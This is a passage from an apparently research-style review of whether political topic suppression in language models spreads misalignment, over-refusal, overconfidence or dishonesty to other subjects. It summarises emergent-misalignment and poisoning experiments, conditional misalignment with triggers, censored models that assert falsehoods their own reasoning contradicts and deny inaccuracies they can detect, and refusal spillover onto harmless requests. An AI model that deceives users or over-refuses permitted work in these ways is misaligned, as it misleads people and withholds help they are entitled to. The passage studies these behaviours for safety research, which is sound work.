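Most of these experiments trained a model only on bad examples. A developer such as DeepSeek would mix political examples with a lot of ordinary training, and the mixture affects how misaligned the model becomes. When Wang and colleagues kept the number of examples at 6,000 and varied the share of bad ones, 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment, as was 25% bad health advice. After they misaligned GPT-4o with insecure code, 35 small updates on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to about 0.1%. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of preventing such misalignment during training and found that mixing in carefully chosen general examples worked best overall.

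Smaller shares of misaligned samples may be enough to make a model less honest. DeTure cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a 1% share reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that the risk persists when few samples are flawed, though the dishonesty becomes less severe as their share falls.

Stopping training early can also help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had already learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task. Evans reports that the gap in misalignment between models trained on secure and insecure code was visible very early and grew gradually. The two findings may be compatible, because a small early gap can easily be statistically insignificant.

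*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompts. With all three, a model could look well behaved on standard questions but remain misaligned on prompts containing certain triggers. If political training had a similar effect, the trigger might be a name such as "Falun Gong".

### Experiments that remove refusals

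The closest tests of the analogy train a model's refusals directly and then measure its behavior on other subjects. Most of them remove refusals, the opposite of suppression.

Betley and colleagues' jailbroken models learned to comply with harmful requests but gave almost no misaligned answers to neutral questions. Changing how readily a model refuses is therefore not enough to produce broad misalignment, at least in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request by filtering refusals out of its training data. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few specific failings, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it wasn't misaligned across the questions generally.

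Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals on a single subject from two chat models with 7 billion weights each. They first collected the models' own refusals, then trained the models to make those refusals less probable:

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log[P_new(refusal) ÷ P_old(refusal)])

Here β sets the strength of the training and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model becomes less likely than the old one to give the refusal. The method never shows the model a harmful answer, so it is a cleaner test than training on bad advice.

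The table shows the percentage of prompts refused before and after the researchers removed refusals on general safety. The last row shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Subject | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
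| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 |

The training targeted safety, but both models also stopped refusing most cybersecurity requests. The change spread less when the target was narrower. Removing Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity cut its refusal rate on that subject from 67% to 6% and on safety from 94% to 64%, but its other refusal rates fell by 6 points or less. Safety and cybersecurity prompts also had similar internal representations before the training, which again suggests that changes spread most between subjects the model represents similarly.

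Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused. The results don't show that either model became malicious or deceptive, and Evans's comparison with jailbroken models suggests that a change in refusals is separate from a change of that kind. The steady MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose checkpoints at which accuracy on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Neither model writes a separate chain of thought, so the scores can't show whether the training would affect one.

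Adding a small set of refusals on the affected subjects repaired some of the damage. Mistral's refusal rate returned to 69.5% on cybersecurity but recovered only to 56.5% on bias. Training on one subject can therefore change refusals on another, even when the developer tries to preserve them.

### An experiment that adds refusals

Kim and Kim (2026) came closer to testing topic suppression in *Refuse without Refusal* by adding refusals for a single keyword. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In the baseline training data, the reply to each harmful request explained the danger without a stock refusal. Five other versions each added a refusal sentence before the explanation whenever the request contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"), which affected about 51 examples per version. They then asked 50 harmless questions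 for each word, such as where to shoot a good photo.

Each version answered fewer questions containing the word it was trained on. For example, the share of "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, and the share of "drug" questions from 80% to 70%. The drop barely spread to other words, except for "money". The baseline model answered 60% of the "money" questions, while each of the four versions trained on a different word answered only 42%. For all other non-target words, each version answered at most one question fewer than the baseline.

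The fall from 30 answers to 21 is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. The four versions don't confirm it independently, because they share most of their training data. If the fall is real, the "money" questions may have been affected because the model was already refusing many of them, so a slight increase in its tendency to refuse would change those answers first.

Kim and Kim also found that over-refusal doesn't depend on a refusal sentence. When they began every safety explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 44% on one test and from 60% to 46% on another. A repeated opening seems to encourage the model to react to surface features of a prompt. This explanation for the spread of refusals is more mundane than a change of character, and it could apply equally to one stock sentence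 about Chinese politics.

Training on curt refusals did not reduce general ability more than training on explanations did. Averaged over six tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9% after training on refusal sentences alone and 53.3% after training on explanations alone. But these models had no habit of reasoning before answering that the training could disrupt, so the result doesn't contradict the large losses in the Safety Tax experiment.

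Neither Kim and Kim nor Mushtaq and colleagues checked for malice, deception or bad advice on unrelated subjects. Nobody appears to have trained a reasoning model to avoid one political topic and then given it a broad conduct test like the one Domingues and colleagues built. Such an experiment would need separate versions for open refusals and false scripted answers, because only the scripted answers closely resemble the data known to cause emergent misalignment. It would also need controls with replies of the same length, because a one-line refusal is far shorter than an ordinary answer and length can affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the apparent recovery of misaligned models after very few good examples came largely from a difference in response length.

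## Stated confidence and honesty outside the restricted topic

A model can be well calibrated on one subject while giving incorrect and dishonest answers on another. Suppose a reasoning model answers 100 mathematics problems, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those problems. When a user asks what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, the model writes in its chain of thought that soldiers killed protesters, then answers that nothing unusual happened that day. This answer is incorrect, because soldiers did kill protesters, and dishonest, because it contradicts the model's chain of thought. The 20 wrong mathematics answers are neither dishonest nor a sign of bad calibration.

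An accuracy benchmark therefore can't show whether topic suppression has made a model overconfident or dishonest on other subjects.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

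ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. The table shows an imaginary model answering the same 100 questions before and after refusal training.

| Stated confidence | Answers before | Right before | Answers after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
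| 75% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 | none |

Before: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03

After: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.15

The model gets 76 questions right both times, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But its expected calibration error (ECE) is five times as high, and the answers it gives with 95% confidence are now wrong one time in five instead of one in twenty.

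A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, if it got 76% of its answers right and stated 76% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero. Refusals can also distort ECE. If a model starts refusing its hardest questions, its ECE on the rest may improve even though it is no better at judging what it knows, so researchers should compare the original and trained versions only on questions that both answer.

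### Confidence without a chain of thought

No published study appears to have measured a reasoning model's calibration on unrelated subjects before and after topic suppression, so the available evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns how a model's confidence changes when it skips its chain of thought, as some suppressed models do.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models. Each model answered a question, assessed its answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including some in which they were less accurate.

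The researchers then edited the chains of thought of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. In one version, they removed the detours and second thoughts, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In another, they closed the chain of thought before it began, as happens in thought suppression. The table shows results on two sets of 1,000 factual questions.

| Working | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
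|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Detours removed | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by only about three points, but it more than tripled the calibration error on TriviaQA and nearly doubled it on NonambigQA. On factual questions like these, skipping the reasoning could make a model much more overconfident while barely changing its accuracy. Removing only the detours raised the calibration error almost as much, so the benefit seems to come from considering alternatives and not from the length of the text.

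Qwen3 should provide a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with or without thinking. But its published thinking-mode figures are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in all 16 columns of the main results, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

In Cyberey and Evans's tests, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model skipped its working on only 2% of everyday prompts. If the skips are unrelated to how hard a question is, the overall ECE can't be higher than the weighted average of the two conditions:

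0.98 × 0.042 + 0.02 × 0.150 ≈ 0.044

That is almost the same as 0.042. The result would be worse if the habit spread. After Twist and colleagues' chemistry training, Qwen3-8B gave no complete working for 40% of school mathematics problems. At that rate, the limit for the 32B model on TriviaQA would be 0.085, about twice its normal error. These estimates assume that a model trained to skip its working would state its confidence the same way as one forced to skip it, which may not be true.

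More thinking doesn't always improve a model's judgments of confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked them to guess the confidence level the panel's scientists had assigned to each one (low, medium, high or very high). As Gemini 2.5 Flash thought for longer, it increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. The model was guessing other people's confidence rather than stating its own, so this isn't calibration in the usual sense. Access to a search engine helped far more than thinking did, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%.

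*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) measured models' own confidence and found that ECE rose modestly when small models' reasoning exceeded 10,000 tokens, but not for DeepSeek-R1. Yoon and colleagues also found that making models continue reasoning with "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration. Refusal training that only shortened very long reasoning might therefore do little harm to calibration, while training that removed the reasoning could do a lot.

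### Confidence after a change to refusals

Removing a model's refusals can change its stated confidence on an unrelated task. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested abliteration, which deletes from a model's weights the internal direction associated with refusing. He compared Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with abliterated copies from a single publisher. Each model read the same briefings on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. The predictions covered 18 separate weeks, and each case was repeated five times. None of the models ever refused, and none predicted better than chance.

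After abliteration, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Before the change, Qwen already almost never stated a confidence of 0.6 or lower. Since it was right only about half the time, the increase made it roughly 11 percentage points more overconfident. Both models also predicted rises more often. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both used fewer words expressing uncertainty, and Qwen's rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words.

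Refusal and confidence are evidently not fully separate in these models' weights. But the two models' confidence moved in opposite directions, so we can't predict from this experiment what adding refusals would do. Fafuła also tested only one edited copy of each model, and the edit may have had side effects unrelated to refusal. The refusals he removed concerned harmful requests, not politics, and the Qwen model writes no separate chain of thought.

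General post-training can change calibration much more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. The study measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave their answers, not by the confidence they stated, and the training covered far more than refusals. Still, without a control, researchers testing suppression could easily blame refusals for overconfidence that nearly any post-training would have caused.

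Calibration also varies with the type of question. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-30B had an ECE of 0.026 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems but 0.181 on TriviaQA's factual questions. Testing only mathematics could therefore miss serious overconfidence about facts.

### Learning to decline what the model does not know

Some developers train a model to refuse questions because it doesn't know the answers, which is a better reason than avoiding a topic. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), earlier studies found that this improves calibration and accuracy on the questions the model still answers, but lowers the share it gets right overall. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, then learn to decline 20, including five it would have got right. It now gets 65 of the other 80 right, or 81%, but its share of all 100 falls from 70% to 65%.

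Topic suppression trains a model to refuse because of the subject, even when it knows the answer, so the training doesn't reward it for recognising the limits of its knowledge. The benefits of teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer are therefore no reason to expect political refusals to improve calibration. Training on political refusals could even weaken the connection between refusing and not knowing, though nobody seems to have tested this.

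Even when a model is trained to refuse questions it gets wrong, the refusals carry over unevenly to new errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with fabrications unrelated to what it knew about the subject, and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. The model then refused 82% of new questions that led to the same kind of fabrication, but only 28% of those where its wrong answer drew on knowledge of the subject. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can also leave a model too cautious or still inclined to make things up.

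*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate on ordinary questions but less likely to decline questions with no proper answer, such as mathematics problems missing a necessary fact. Their performance at declining such questions fell by 24% on average, although *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only two pairs of models. A reasoning model that often refuses political questions may therefore rarely admit ignorance about other topics.

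### From open refusal to false assertion

Responses to a restricted question differ in how far they mislead the user. If someone asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a model might respond in any of these ways:

1. **Open refusal.** The model replies that it can't discuss the subject. The user knows that there is an answer and that the model hasn't given it.
2. **Evasion.** The model describes the square's architecture. Everything it writes may be true, but the user may not notice that it has avoided the question.
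3. **Claimed ignorance.** The model replies that it has no information about any such event. If it does have the information, this is a false statement about itself.
4. **False assertion.** The model replies that nobody died. The user leaves with a false belief about the world.

The order is only approximate, since a clever evasion may mislead people more than an unconvincing claim of ignorance. False claims of ignorance are also hard to identify because they look the same as real ignorance. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to hide knowledge they had, in order to test ways of extracting it. But nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model starts with a list of what the model knows.

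Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked four models the same question about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One recited propaganda, one gave the facts, one made up an account and one avoided the question. In one family of models, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while scores for slanted answers rose to their highest level. Counting only refusals would have suggested that the censorship had ended. The slant scores are fairly rough, because a single language model assigned them, and in a related test AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as a human did.

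### What DeepSeek-R1 left out of its answers

In June 2025, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared R1's workings with its final answers on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the press. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic, using DeepSeek's own online service, and calculated a relevance score for each reply:

relevance = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the working) × 100

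Twelve prompts produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, or 11% of the total, the model's reasoning contained at least one keyword and its answer contained none. These cases mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Earlier research on Chinese social media censorship found the same sensitivity to collective action.

The researchers also asked R1 about 20 unrestricted topics, such as global warming and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. No replies were blocked, and every answer contained at least one keyword. This is only weak evidence against spillover, because even if R1 dropped every keyword from 14% of its answers on unrestricted topics, a sample of 20 would include no such answer about one time in twenty.

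Keywords are a poor measure of honesty, because an answer can repeat all of them and still be false, or use none and be true. The 72 answers are probably best described as evasions, and the audit doesn't show how many of the others contained false statements. Some omissions could also have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which almost certainly produced the error messages.

In another test, the researchers gave each of R1's reasoning traces to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's real answers used the word "government" less often than V3's on 77 of the broader topics and more often on 29. This could be a sign of suppression, or it could be because V3 is a different model and received the reasoning as a new prompt. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 may have used because it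 was commenting on the text it was given.

A model whose written reasoning matches its answer is not necessarily honest, because training that penalises particular thoughts can remove them from the reasoning without changing the model's underlying behaviour.

### Falsehoods that censored models can recognise

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) checked censored models' answers against facts and then looked for evidence that the models knew those facts. They wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Covid, and kept 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They built a list of more than 1,500 facts by collecting answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, keeping the claims that recurred and having another model verify them.

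Each model answered every question ten times. The table shows the share of answers that contradicted at least one listed fact, the share that were refusals, and the average share of the listed facts that an answer mentioned. All the models except GPT-4.1 mini wrote a chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals | Facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 3.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
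| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 7.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.8% | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43.9% | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8% | 19.0% | 25.4% |

All five censored models asserted falsehoods at least twice as often as they refused. The exact rates don't apply to questions about China in general, because the researchers chose questions that tended to produce false answers. GPT-4.1 mini also had an advantage, since the list of facts came from its own answers.

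A false answer is dishonest only if the model has the correct information. To test whether R1 had it, the researchers preceded each sensitive question with 16 questions and truthful answers on other subjects. R1's falsehood rate fell from 37.6% to 13.1%, and the share of facts it mentioned rose from 14.8% to 74.4%. Since the examples didn't supply these facts, R1 must already have had most of the facts it had been leaving out or contradicting.

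The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers but presented them as another model's, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better on the same answers, flagging 90% and 6% respectively. The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify, which made the task easier. Recognising a falsehood afterwards doesn't prove that the model represented it as false while writing it, but together with R1's recovered facts, it makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of these answers.

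Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 96% of its untruthful answers when they were presented as another model's. When the researchers asked whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it answered yes for only 21% of them. So it often denied inaccuracies that it was able to detect.

Qwen3-32B asserted a falsehood in 36.6% of its answers both with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not make its answers more honest. A chain of thought improved calibration on ordinary factual questions in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, but it evidently doesn't overcome a trained tendency to answer questions about restricted topics falsely.

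### Whether the dishonesty reaches other topics

Researchers can measure honesty separately from knowledge by comparing what a model states in neutral conditions with what it states under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a plain question to find out what the model treats as true. It then gives the model a reason to state something else, such as a request to reassure customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances. The benchmark counts the model as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer. Most of the models tested lied more than a third of the time, and the more accurate models were not necessarily more honest.

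Running MASK on R1 and on Perplexity's decensored R1 1776 would test whether political suppression affects honesty on other subjects. No such comparison seems to have been published for this or any other pair of models. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports deception rates on MASK of 61% and 64% for R1 under two sets of conditions, compared with 26% and 31% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's recent models also avoid Chinese politics, so political suppression alone can't explain the difference.

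The 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021) test resistance to popular misconceptions, which is closer to correctness than to honesty. Depending on how researchers score the answers, a cautious non-answer can also count as truthful. Higher scores after refusal training may therefore not mean that a model has become more honest. The RealSafe-R1 models all improved on TruthfulQA. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), removing a model's refusals lowered its TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions moved by at most one.

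The same study of criminal law found that a tendency to refuse can affect what a model leaves out. The original model toned down or omitted sensitive material in 12.3% of its summaries of court documents, compared with 3.7% after the researchers removed its refusals. The researchers read some of the summaries themselves and confirmed that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence. A lawyer reading such a summary could not tell that anything was missing. The tendency to refuse thus spilled over into a task where nobody wants a refusal, although it came from safety training and the material resembled what the model had learned to refuse.

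Set answers on political topics are closer to falsehoods than to refusals, so experiments that train a model to give false answers on one subject are also relevant. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained four models on 1,500 questions about geography, history, science, music and films. In each version, the 300 answers on one subject were false and the other 1,200 were true. The researchers then asked the trained models new questions that the original models had answered correctly.

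| Model | Wrong on the target subject | Wrong on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The false answers stayed almost entirely within the target subject. The researchers had no control model trained only on true answers, so some of the errors in other subjects may be unrelated to the training on false ones. However, the training data included correct answers on every other subject tested, which probably helped contain the falsehoods. A developer who mixes political training with plenty of ordinary questions would provide similar protection.

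Vaugrante and colleagues did find a broader change in another experiment. After they trained models on 100 false answers to general trivia questions, the average score for toxic language rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Again, they had no control trained on true answers. The training also taught the models to answer very briefly, and a blunt one-line reply to a provocative question may look more toxic than a careful paragraph.

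Narrow training on bad answers can reduce honesty under pressure. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on good or bad answers in one field and tested it on parts of MASK. On questions asking for facts, the model's honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. It was 38.0 after wrong medical advice and 55.1 after correct advice. But training on wrong mathematics didn't lower honesty on requests for disinformation, and the model trained on the most severely insecure code did no worse than the original on a separate deception test.

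The researchers also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instructions. With 1% bad advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell 25% below the original model's, while Llama's fell 8%. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed even with larger amounts, and was 77.4% with both 0% and 5% bad advice. A model can therefore become less honest without becoming less accurate on a mathematics benchmark.

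The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Vaugrante and colleagues asked plain factual questions on subjects where the training data had rewarded true answers. Hu and colleagues gave the model a reason to lie, in situations that the ordinary training data probably didn't cover. A model trained to avoid political topics might answer plain questions about geography correctly yet be more likely to mislead a customer, although set answers are less clearly harmful than bad medical advice.

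Refusal training might also affect what a model reports about itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model would report noticing it. Removing the internal direction for refusal improved detection in all five models, after allowing for false alarms, while removing a random direction mostly didn't help. The largest gains ranged from 15 to 58 percentage points, though the average gain in one model was negligible. This somewhat supports DeTure's argument that trained denials make a model's other statements about itself less reliable.

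Yet ordinary safety training evidently doesn't prevent a model from reporting accurately on its own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence in its predictions had an expected calibration error of only 0.017. GPT-5.2's was 0.095, and 80% of its wrong predictions came with the highest possible confidence.

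Training a model to be honest on some subjects can also make it more honest on others. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), models trained on truthful answers became more truthful on kinds of questions excluded from the training. Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to be honest on subjects unrelated to Chinese politics, and the share of sensitive facts it revealed over ten attempts rose from 26% to 73%. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so some of that gain may have come from weakening the censorship rather than from the model learning to be more honest in general.

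How training affects a model's honesty elsewhere may depend on what the model itself treats as true. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit that their earlier answers were false, which made them more honest in other situations. The benefit largely disappeared when the model would not itself have given the false answers. The same happened on hard questions that the model always got wrong, if the training made it admit to errors it didn't recognise. Matching the admissions to the model's own beliefs restored much of the benefit.

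If dishonesty spreads in the same way, the risk from a set answer would depend on whether the model has learned that the answer is false. Training a model to deny killings described in thousands of its training documents would teach it to contradict what it has learned, and this could plausibly carry over to other subjects. The same denial would be much less likely to make a model dishonest elsewhere if the model had never learned about the killings.
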